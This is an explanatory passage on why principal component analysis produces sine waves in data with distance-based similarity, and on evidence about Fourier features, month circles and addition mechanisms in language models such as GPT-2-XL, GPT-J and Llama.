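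## Sine waves that come from the data or the method

The small networks in the last three sections learned tasks with a known algebra, and researchers mostly disagreed about how the networks used it. But sine waves also appear in voting records, maps of human genes and the paths of random walks, where nothing computes with them. There, they come from how similarity between items decreases with distance and how PCA summarises that similarity. A circle inside a language model may have the same origin.

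### Why PCA finds waves

PCA starts from a table of covariances, which measure how strongly each pair of items varies together. PCA's components are the *eigenvectors* of this table. Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per item, and multiplying it by the table scales every number by the same factor. This factor, the *eigenvalue*, is the variance along that component.

Suppose that n items are evenly spaced round a circle, and that the covariance of two items depends only on the distance between them. Write c(d) for the covariance of items d places apart, so that c(d) = c(−d). Each row of the table is then the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry returning to the front. Such a table is *circulant*. If we multiply it by a cosine of frequency k, entry i of the result is

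Σ c(d) cos(2πk(i − d)/n) = [Σ c(d) cos(2πkd/n)] cos(2πki/n),

with both sums running once round the circle. Expanding the cosine on the left also gives a sine term, but the contributions of d and −d to it cancel. The result is the original wave times a number, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same calculation works for sines.

The argument works because shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, which is also why waves suit modular addition. It doesn't depend on what the items are or how they were measured. The function c only determines how much variance each frequency gets, through the sum in square brackets.

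For example, take twelve items on a ring. Let each have a covariance of 1 with itself, 0.6 with its neighbours, 0.3 with items two places away, 0.1 with items three places away and 0 with the rest. After PCA subtracts the average item, the variance divides like this:

| Frequency | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 52.0% | 24.4% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

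The first two components are a sine and a cosine of frequency 1, so plotting one against the other puts the twelve items on a perfect circle in the right order, even though nothing in this example computes addition modulo 12. The low frequencies come first because nearby items are similar. If the items were unrelated, every frequency would have the same variance, and waves would explain no more of the variance than any other axes.

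The ends of a line break the symmetry, but only slightly if the line is long. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, explain that the eigenvectors are then close to sinusoids. On a square grid, they are close to two-dimensional cosines, the family of functions that JPEG uses to compress images. The first two components are usually perpendicular gradients, and the next two look like a saddle and a mound. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, likewise relates the components of physical systems on a grid to their Fourier transform.

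### The principal components of a random walk

Sine waves appear even in a random walk. When a point takes random steps through a space with thousands of dimensions, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between its positions at times s and t is then approximately proportional to |s − t|, so it again depends only on the separation between the two times.

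For a long walk, let time run from 0 to 1. A component f(t) with variance λ must then satisfy

−½ ∫ |s − t| f(s) ds = λ f(t) + constant,

where the factor −½ converts squared distances into covariances. Differentiating twice gives f(t) = −λ f″(t), and only sines and cosines have this property. Differentiating once shows that the slope of f is zero at both ends, because PCA has made f average to zero. That leaves cos(πkt) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with λ = 1/(π²k²). These variances add up to 1/6, so component k has a share of 6/(π²k²). The first four shares are about 61%, 15%, 7% and 4%.

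In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derived the same formula by treating the covariance matrix of a long walk as approximately circulant. They tested it on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found excellent agreement. They say the first two components together explain about 80% of the variance, though their formula gives 76%. The steps can follow any distribution with zero mean and finite covariance, as long as they can vary in many more independent directions than there are steps.

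A random path through thousands of dimensions has three quarters of its variance in its first two principal components. The path forms a smooth parabola when plotted on those two, because they follow cos(πt) and cos(2πt), and cos(2πt) equals 2cos²(πt) − 1. Other pairs of components give looping Lissajous curves.

This matters for plots of how a neural network's weights change during training. Researchers had made such plots with PCA and noticed that the first two components contained most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein made the same plots for ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, over 150,000 training steps. In the middle of training, the path of the weights looked much like a random walk. The components' variances also matched those of a random walk, except that the first was too large, particularly near the end of training. A simpler linear classifier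 behaved more like a random walk with a pull towards a central point.

The smooth curve and the concentration of variance are therefore weak evidence that training follows a simple path. The oversized first component is more informative, because a random walk does not produce it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein attribute it to a steady drift in one direction.

### Migrations, brain rhythms and votes

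A misreading of such waves influenced population genetics for decades. From the late 1970s, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to gene frequencies across whole continents, mapped the components, and interpreted the gradients and waves on the maps as traces of particular migrations.

Novembre and Stephens tested this by simulating populations on a 31-by-31 grid with a constant, uniform migration rate. The simulations included no large expansion from one region to another, yet the components had the usual gradients, saddles and mounds. In four of ten independent runs, the first component ran along the same diagonal, from north-west to south-east. Cavalli-Sforza's migrations may still have happened, but the maps are poor evidence for them because ordinary local mixing produces similar patterns. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville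 and colleagues, 2012) later introduced versions of PCA that correct for the effect.

The waves can still contain real information about which populations are neighbours. Greenish warblers live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau, but the birds at the two ends of the ring do not interbreed where they meet in Siberia, so genetically, the populations form a line. When Novembre and Stephens applied PCA to the birds' genetic markers, they got an open horseshoe rather than a closed circle, and the first component varied with each bird's position along the line.

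In neuroscience, researchers risk mistaking an oscillating component for an oscillation in the brain. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn applied PCA to signals that were smooth in time or space, and to brief signals shifted in time, and obtained oscillating components. Dyer and Kording (2023) describe this work in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*. Suppose a neuron responds with one short burst in each trial, and the burst is equally likely to come at any moment. The covariance between the neuron's activity at two moments then depends mostly on the interval between them, so PCA produces waves even though no trial contains an oscillation.

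Dyer and Kording add that very different datasets can have similar components, so it is hard to tell where a component came from. Other methods have the same weakness. For example, jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for rotating patterns in neural activity, can find rotations in data that have none.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) provide the third case in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, which analyses 669 votes in the US House of Representatives in 2005. They used how often each pair of 401 members disagreed as the distance between them. Because they trusted only the small distances, they compressed the large ones. They then applied multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

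Diaconis and colleagues showed that a single political dimension is enough to produce the bend in each horseshoe. In their model, legislators stand at equal intervals on a line from left to right. Each bill divides the line at a random point, and everyone on the same side votes the same way. The chance that two legislators disagree is the distance between them. Moving along the line changes one vote at a time, each on a different bill, so the voting records resemble the positions of a random walk.

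For a single group of legislators at positions x from 0 to 1, the first two axes are close to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)).

When there are two well-separated parties, the first axis separates them, and the next two sort the members within each party.

Diaconis and colleagues correct the claim that the second axis is a quadratic function of the first. The claim is true of the random walk's parabola but not of their horseshoe. The sine above peaks about 93% of the way along the line and then falls, so the curve turns back on itself near both tips. Ranking legislators by the first axis alone would therefore misplace the most extreme ones.

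The order along the curve was still meaningful. It mostly agreed with the scores that the advocacy group Americans for Democratic Action gave members for their votes on 20 bills. The main exceptions were some relatively liberal Republicans. Two of them both scored 15% but ranked 248th and 373rd along the curve. Each had taken the liberal side on three bills, but the two had none of those bills in common.

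### Months, years and places in language models

Language models represent the months of the year on a circle and historical years on a winding curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces both shapes to how often words occur near each other. In the English Wikipedia, the rate at which two months appear together, relative to chance, depends mainly on how many months apart they are. This is the condition that makes a table circulant, and Karkada and colleagues call it *translation symmetry* because moving both months forward by the same amount doesn't change the rate.

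To connect these statistics to a model's vectors, they used word embeddings of the kind that word2vec produces. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from which words appear together. Karkada and colleagues did not run word2vec itself. They calculated embeddings from a table that, according to earlier work, gives approximately the same result. Its entry for words i and j is

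(P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)],

where P_i is the frequency of word i and P_ij is the frequency of the pair within 16 words of each other. The entry is positive if the words appear together more often than chance. The embeddings are the table's leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's size. If the vectors are long enough and the table has no negative eigenvalues, the inner products of the month vectors reproduce the entries for the months. The circulant argument then shows that the months' components are waves.

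The theory also predicts how strong each wave should be. If similarity falls exponentially with distance and there are many words on the circle, the variance at frequency n is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ measures how slowly similarity falls. For large σ, this is nearly proportional to 1/n², as in the random walk. Years lie on a line, so their curve is open. It is a horseshoe too, because at one value of σ its equations are the ones that Diaconis and colleagues derived for legislators.

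The predictions matched embeddings of 25,000 words from Wikipedia and the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. They were accurate for the frequencies and relative strengths of the waves, but usually not for their overall size, because the real table does have negative eigenvalues. The curve for years also has kinks around the two world wars, because Wikipedia's many articles about them weaken the symmetry. For the 48 contiguous US states, the components vary gradually across the map, roughly as they would on a grid. But in Gemma, Karkada and colleagues had to exclude the largest component for the states, which depended on whether a state's name took two tokens.

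The months' links with the many other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", are enough to recover the calendar. When Karkada and colleagues set every month-to-month entry in the table to its chance level, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when choosing the axes because of its other meaning.) Ten strongly seasonal words were enough by themselves, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

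The month circle is present in these models and is not created by PCA, because the inner products between the month vectors depend on the interval between the months before anyone chooses axes. This supports one of the three claims an analyst might make about a network, that its activations are sparse in a Fourier basis.

It also explains why a linear probe can read quantities such as the year from the activations. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can estimate the year by weighting the waves correctly. Karkada and colleagues prove that the best probe's error shrinks as it receives more components, and confirm the predicted rate using Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020.

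But neither result is evidence that the model computes with the waves. A table of word embeddings contains the month circle even though it has no layers that could add five months to November. Finding the same circle in Gemma therefore does not show that Gemma adds months by rotating it. Karkada and colleagues think language models use this geometry, and they cite other research on addition and line breaks in support. They could be right, since a network may well use structure that its training text supplies. Interventions are needed to find out, both for the month circle and for the periodic spikes in number embeddings.

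Even without an intervention, we can see that the modular addition transformer differs from the month circle. In the month circle, frequency 1 is the strongest, as the word statistics predict. The transformer's key frequencies did not include 1, and they varied from run to run. If its waves had come from neighbouring numbers being alike, frequency 1 should have been the strongest in every run.

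## Number tokens: periodic spikes with and without usable structure

The months of the year form a cycle, but whole numbers do not, since counting past 999 does not lead back to 0. Number embeddings in language models are periodic all the same. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, applied the Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL, a language model from OpenAI with 1.5 billion parameters. They found spikes at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and similar patterns in two other models, RoBERTa and Phi-2. (A wave's period is the number of steps in one full cycle, so frequency k on N numbers has a period of N/k.)

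These periods are all found in functions of a number's last digit. Any such function is a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, for the same reason that a function of the remainder modulo 3 contained only the constant and frequency 4 on the 12-hour clock. The spikes therefore suggest that the embeddings encode the last digit. But later experiments found that some networks have the same spikes even though a linear probe cannot read the last digit from them at all.

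### Rough size and last digit

Zhou and colleagues investigated whether GPT-2-XL uses these waves to add. They first fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. Each of its 48 layers has an attention module and an MLP. All these modules add their outputs to one running total, so the researchers could work out how each module changed the logits.

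For 15 + 93, some of the modules raised the logits of all numbers near 108, while others raised the logits of every even number or every number ending in 8. These contributions complement each other, because a rough estimate is enough to choose between numbers ending in 8, such as 98, 108 and 118.

To test this division of labour, the researchers filtered the modules' outputs, replacing each with the nearest vector whose effect on the logits contained no waves from a chosen frequency band. The boundary between low and high frequencies was at a period of 10.4, so the last-digit waves all counted as high.

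| Filtered modules | Accuracy without low frequencies | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP only | 35.9% | 98.1% |

The MLPs mostly supply the rough estimate, and attention supplies more of the last digit, but their roles overlap. Filtering the low frequencies from both attention and the MLPs does more damage than filtering them from the MLPs alone, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of their paper that attention also contributes to the estimate.

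The errors also fit this account, though some are better evidence than others. Without high frequencies in attention, the wrong answers were off by less than 6. Some blurring of this kind would happen whatever the mechanism, because slow waves cannot form a sharp peak. Without low frequencies in the MLPs, the wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, which is more informative. Fast waves of every period would still have peaked together only at the right answer, so these errors suggest that the waves the model relied on repeat every ten numbers. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave of period 2, the model's answers had the correct parity 99.59% of the time.

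The researchers traced the periodic components to pre-training. A GPT-2-XL trained on the sums starting from random weights reached 94.44% accuracy, with wrong answers off by at most 2, and had no spikes in its embeddings or its modules' outputs. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 53.95% from random weights. When the researchers gave it the pre-trained number embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs, and the periodic components appeared in most of its layers. This shows that the pre-trained embeddings contain something useful for addition. But they also contain information about size, so the experiment cannot show that the periodic components made the difference.

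The paper's claims about other models have less support. In GPT-J and Phi-2, it found sparse logits, and 93% and 73% of the models' errors, respectively, were multiples of 10. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, only the answers were available, and every error was a multiple of 10. Forgetting to carry in column addition produces the same kind of error, so this pattern is weak evidence that the models use waves.

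### The same spikes without a model

The same four researchers and a fifth later found the spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every pre-trained system they examined (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Convergent Evolution*). These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText, which are similar to word2vec's. The spikes also appeared, without any model, in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. This is probably because people write round numbers more often. A count that is higher at every multiple of ten contains all the last-digit waves.

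*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the number embeddings of most models it surveyed had wave-like patterns, but that those of OLMo 2 32B resembled these patterns very little.

Fu and colleagues call the shared spikes *spectral convergence*. They distinguish it from *geometric convergence*, in which a linear probe can also read a number's remainder from its embedding. To compare the two, they trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. The networks had around 300 million parameters and a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. They included a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a recent kind of recurrent network) and an LSTM (a recurrent design from the 1990s).

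The scores below are Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. At period 10, where guessing is right 10% of the time, a κ of 85 means the probe is right about 87% of the time.

| System | κ at period 2 | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Count of each number in the text | chance | chance |

All four had clear spikes, and the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer. The researchers tested each probe on numbers it had not seen in training, which was essential because each embedding had 1,024 entries and there were only 1,000 numbers.

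### Why a spike is not enough

The power at a frequency is the squared size of the Fourier coefficient, summed over the entries of the embedding and divided here by N, the number of tokens. For a period T that divides N, let Φ be the total power at the *harmonics* of T, which are the non-constant waves that repeat every T numbers. If we sort the numbers into T classes by their remainder modulo T and average the embeddings in each class, every other non-constant wave cancels. Fu and colleagues use this to prove that Φ/N equals the variance of the class averages, which they call the *between-class scatter*.

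Their theorem has two parts:

- If Φ is zero, no linear probe can classify the remainder better than chance.
- For any T, however large Φ is, there are embeddings with at least that much power on which the best linear classifier beats guessing by as little as one likes.

The first part is slightly too strong. Zero power makes the class averages equal, so logistic regression, the probe the researchers used, does no better than chance. But other linear classifiers may still do better. Suppose three even numbers have embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers all have embedding 0. Both classes average zero, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. Perfect separation does require some power, because classes with equal averages can't be perfectly separated by a linear classifier.

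The proof of the second part uses embeddings with a single entry. Take N = 100 and T = 10. Each number is n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit and m its tens digit, and its embedding is

e(n) = Ar + Bm.

In every class, the tens digits run from 0 to 9, so the second term averages 4.5B and the class average is Ar + 4.5B. The digits 0 to 9 have a variance of 8.25, so the class averages have a variance of 8.25A² and the harmonics have a total power of 100 × 8.25A² = 825A². B affects only the *within-class scatter*, the variance of the embeddings around their own class average, which is 8.25B².

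With A = 1, three values of B give the following:

| B | Meaning of e(n) | Power at period 10 | Power at the two nearest frequencies | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Last digit, slightly shifted | 262 | 0.0003 and 0.0002 | 100% |
| 1 | Sum of the two digits | 262 | 3.2 and 2.2 | 19% |
| 10 | The number itself | 262 | 321 and 218 | 19% |

When B is 0.01, the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3.00 and 3.09, well away from those ending in 4. When B is 10, the numbers are in their ordinary order, so the last digits cycle from 0 to 9. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, one for each digit, and the best cuts get just 19 numbers right. When B is 1, each number lies at the sum of its digits, which has 19 possible values. Numbers with the same sum all have different last digits, so any label is right for at most one of them. When B is 10 or 1, the best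 accuracy with N numbers is 1/10 + 9/N, which approaches chance as N grows.

The digit sum illustrates the problem better than the number itself. If the embedding is simply n, the power at period 10 is just as high as before, but there is no spike because the neighbouring frequencies are about as strong. Fu and colleagues take B larger than 9A in their proof, which is close to this case, so the proof is about power rather than spikes. The digit sum does have a prominent spike, and the probe still fails on it.

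### Scatter in a thousand dimensions

A probe cannot avoid within-class scatter on a single line, but a real embedding has many dimensions, so a probe can use some directions and not others. If the terms Ar and Bm lay along perpendicular axes, a probe could recover Ar without interference from Bm, however large B was. The probe's accuracy therefore depends on how much scatter lies in the directions that would separate the classes.

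Fu and colleagues measured this with Fisher's discriminant, the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction. At period 10, the LSTM's ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's, even though the LSTM had more power at that period. The power spectrum cannot be used to see this difference because it sums over all the entries of the embedding, which discards the directions of the signal and the scatter.

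The researchers attribute the LSTM's low ratio to very uneven scatter, with 8,569 times as much variance in some directions as in others. But uneven scatter would not obscure the last-digit signal if that signal lay in the directions with little scatter, so the discriminant is more direct evidence that the classes overlap.

### What the text contributes

Number counts alone produce spikes but not readable remainders. To find out what makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on altered versions of the text, or limited which tokens could influence one another.

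| Change | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Windows of eight tokens | 51.7 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | chance |

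The spikes were nearly identical in every case. The numbers in the last row were drawn at random to match how often each number occurs in the original text, which removed every link between a number and its context. This is the clearest evidence that the spikes can come from counts alone.

Several kinds of context make the remainders readable. The words around a number matter a great deal, since κ was 45.0 even when no two numbers could interact. Karkada and colleagues found something similar for months, which still formed a circle after the researchers removed the direct links between them. Two methods that build number embeddings only from counts of which tokens appear near each other scored 27.1 and 29.3, so the transformer extracted more from the same text.

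A probe can score low even when the information is present. In the unaltered run, κ was 63.5 for the remainder modulo 5, meaning the probe was right about 71% of the time. But the last digit determines this remainder, and the last-digit probe was right 87% of the time. The modulo 5 probe probably did worse because it had to group numbers that may lie far apart, such as those ending in 3 and those ending in 8. Scores for the remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 were near chance, but some of these remainders become readable in larger models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4 modulo 7 and 92.0 modulo 9.

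### Architecture and optimiser

LSTMs with four and twelve layers both stayed at chance, so a lack of depth does not explain the failure. The LSTM's spectrum resembled that of the raw counts, which Fu and colleagues take to suggest that its embeddings contained little information about numbers beyond how often they occur. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised κ to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10, and reduced the unevenness of the scatter from 8,569 to 1,048. The failure therefore came from how the layers were connected rather than from recurrence itself, as the success of Gated DeltaNet also suggests.

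The optimiser, which is the rule for turning errors into changes of the weights, had a smaller effect. These are the scores at period 10 with two common optimisers:

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

The LSTM was trained with AdamW, so the fair comparison is with the transformer's AdamW result of 72.1, which is still far from chance. Neither optimiser was best for every network, and the choice of optimiser barely changed the spectra.

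### Learning from sums instead of text

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from random weights only on addition. The result depended on how the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, divided the numbers. With tokens of up to three digits, 123,456 + 456,789 becomes two smaller sums. The right-hand tokens give 456 + 789 = 1,245, so the network has to write 245 and carry 1. The left-hand tokens then give 123 + 456 + 1 = 580. Each output token is therefore the result of addition modulo 1,000 with a carry.

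With both optimisers, networks trained on sums of up to nine digits had sharp spikes and nearly perfect probe scores for the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. The researchers used the same table of vectors to read numbers and score answers, so learning to output sums modulo 1,000 also shaped the input embeddings.

When every number and answer fitted in one token, no sum wrapped around. In this setting, the spectra varied with the optimiser and the random initialisation, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, only one of the two runs eventually generalised to unseen sums. These results are consistent with those from the earlier GPT-2-XL, which learned single-token addition from random weights without developing spikes.

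Because the nine-digit and three-digit tasks differ in more than their tokens, the researchers trained networks on six-digit sums with two tokenizers. Only the tokenizer that split the numbers into three-digit pieces led to spikes and readable remainders. The other needs far more number tokens, and each occurs less often in training, so the lack of wrap-around may not be the only reason it failed.

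The base of the numbers also affected which remainders the networks learned. In base 15, the probes were perfect modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 each split into smaller factors that share no divisor above 1, while 16 does not. That may explain why base 16 favoured no particular remainder, but the base-16 networks could still have used waves. The modulus 113 is prime, so it has no such factors either, and transformers learned to add modulo 113 using waves whose frequencies varied from run to run.

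### Did earlier work infer too much?

Fu and colleagues say that their own 2024 paper and the modular addition study by Nanda and colleagues both inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra. They call this inference unreliable, and the LSTM shows that it is. On the project page for *Convergent Evolution*, they describe spikes as "a weak diagnostic".

The criticism does not fit the modular addition study well. Besides examining the spectrum, Nanda and colleagues removed the key directions and found that the network then did worse than guessing. Their training pairs were a random sample of all possible pairs, so every number occurred about equally often, and unequal counts could not have produced the spikes.

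The criticism of the 2024 paper is partly right. The filtering experiments did test whether waves in the modules' outputs affect GPT-2-XL's answers, and the different roles of attention and the MLPs do not follow from the spectrum. Fu and colleagues also found in the newer paper that a probe on GPT-2-XL's embeddings scores 99.4 at period 10, so in this model the spikes do accompany last digits that a probe can read. But the filters did not change the embeddings. The 2024 paper relied on spectra alone for RoBERTa's embeddings and for the claim that Fourier features are common across pre-trained models, so the criticism holds there.

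A good probe score is stronger evidence than a spike, but it does not show that a model uses the last digit. Fu and colleagues found that their original transformer learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. But the random draws had removed everything the second network could have learned about numbers from context, so readable last digits may not be why the original learned faster. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built from sine waves can decode numbers accurately in many layers of several models, but this does not show what those layers do with the numbers.

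Interventions can test whether a model uses its Fourier components. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) studies modular addition and subtraction in synthetic languages. When researchers kept only the average MLP activation and five Fourier components, the models still solved the tasks. Removing those five components lowered accuracy by about 99 percentage points. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama, a language model from Meta, uses base-10 addition even in questions about cyclic concepts.

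One could test the addition method that Zhou and colleagues propose by replacing only the last-digit waves in GPT-2-XL's embedding of 15 with those of 17. If the model uses this method, its answer to 15 + 93 should change from 108 to 110, because the new last digit is 0 and the rough estimate is still about 108. Replacing waves of an unrelated period should not change the answer.

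## Months and weekdays in Llama: a circle that the calculation does not use

To find the month that comes six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using waves that suit decimal numbers, and only later converts 14 into February. It does not go six steps round a circle, even though the problem is addition modulo 12 and language models represent the months on a circle. Small transformers do use a similar method to add modulo 113, by rotating angles.

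The guess had good evidence behind it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large dictionary. They then tested these models and Llama 3 8B on questions such as "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 125 of the 144 month questions and 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143 and 29. GPT-2 answered only 10 month questions and 8 weekday questions correctly despite having both circles, so a circle is not enough to do the task.

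To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circle, Engels and colleagues took the activations on the word for the day or month and found a plane in which the names form a circle. They then moved the activation to another name's point in that plane and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the models use the circle to identify the day or month the question starts from.

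The intervention can't distinguish a model that adds by moving round the circle from one that converts the month to a number first. If the intervention changes August to October and the task is to add six months, both models will output April. The first moves six steps round the circle from October, while the second converts October to 10, adds 6, and converts 16 back into a month. Engels and colleagues described the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, which goes beyond what the intervention shows.

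### Numbers as a helix

A similar clock-like account exists for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. They described the activation on the token for a number a as

helix(a) = ua + Σ [v_T cos(2πa/T) + w_T sin(2πa/T)],

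where u, v_T and w_T are fitted vectors and the sum runs over the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, the point goes round a circle while it moves along a line, which traces a helix. The periods 2, 5 and 10 match spikes in the number representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark added 100 because that wave was strong too and because people write numbers in base 10.

To test the formula, they ran GPT-J on a different sum, a′ + b, and replaced the activation for a′ with the formula's value for a. They then measured how much the logit of the answer a + b rose:

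| Replacement for the activation | Rise in the logit of a + b |
|---|---|
| The model's own activation for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The waves without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, but it had no effect when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting. So these coordinates preserve most of the information GPT-J needs to add a number. They are less complete for other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the nine principal components did better than the helix.

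The same formula, applied to a + b, fits the activations on the last token of the prompt, sometimes better than 27 principal components do. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to this token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then compute the waves for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert the waves into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm also ends with sines and cosines of a + b, so finding these in the activations does not show which algorithm produced them. The a + b helix explained less in Llama than in the other two models.

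When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is usually off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the later layers, which promote answers in a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, so a + b − 10 and a + b + 10 also get high scores. Forgotten carries are an unlikely explanation, because problems where the answer was 10 too low were no more likely than others to require a carry from the last digits.

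### Waves or many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) offer a rival account, arguing that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". For the question 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the answer has a certain remainder when divided by some number. Each raises the right answer's logit a little, and together they make it the highest.

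For each of the four basic operations, Nikankin and colleagues took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers. They matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to at least one simple rule. A neuron counted as a match if the prompts that activated it most overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers. The researchers then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on questions the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other questions fell less. They chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that human expectations may have shaped the list.

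The two accounts partly overlap. A neuron that is active when the answer is odd follows a simple rule, and its activity is also a constant plus a wave of period 2. A rule for answers that end in 5 contains only the constant and the last-digit waves. An analyst will therefore find Fourier features in a network that uses rules about remainders. The range neurons fit less well, because a neuron that is active only between 150 and 180 does not have a periodic pattern. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only one part of a more complex mechanism.

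The two accounts also differ on whether the neurons work together. In the Clock account, the neurons for one period jointly produce an angle, so each neuron's output can be interpreted only alongside the others', while in the heuristics account each neuron contributes separately.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described addition in yet another way. They studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku through a more readable substitute for its MLPs. The substitute has 30 million features, few of which are active on any input. An *attribution graph* then traces how the active features affect one another and the answer. In addition problems, one feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. This feature resembles an entry in an addition table. It distinguishes 6 + 9 from 7 + 8, which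 a wave in a + b would treat alike.

The difference may come partly from the method. Engels and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder is likely to split a circle among many dictionary vectors, because describing every point with the same two vectors would be less sparse. Anthropic's features are also trained to be sparse, so the method could be representing a smoother pattern as a table of digit pairs. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses to test with interventions, and say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

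*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same types of feature in single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including a neuron in layer 21 that tracks the last digit of the sum. It notes that Nikankin and colleagues had already found such neurons. At least in Llama, the rules and Anthropic's features may therefore describe some of the same neurons. A model also need not use only one method. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models often run simple heuristics alongside more general mechanisms.

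### Finding where Llama adds

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B rotates its circles to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. They allowed offsets of up to two full cycles, so a question could ask which month comes twenty months after October. The table groups the questions by their sum before it wraps round, counting January and Monday as 1.

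| Sum before wrapping | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| In the second cycle | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| In the third cycle | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

If Llama calculated on a circle, finding the month four months after November should be no harder than finding the month four months after January. Llama did worse on questions that passed the end of the year, which suggests that its calculation has a beginning and an end. But those questions also tend to have larger offsets, which could explain the difference, so this is only weak evidence.

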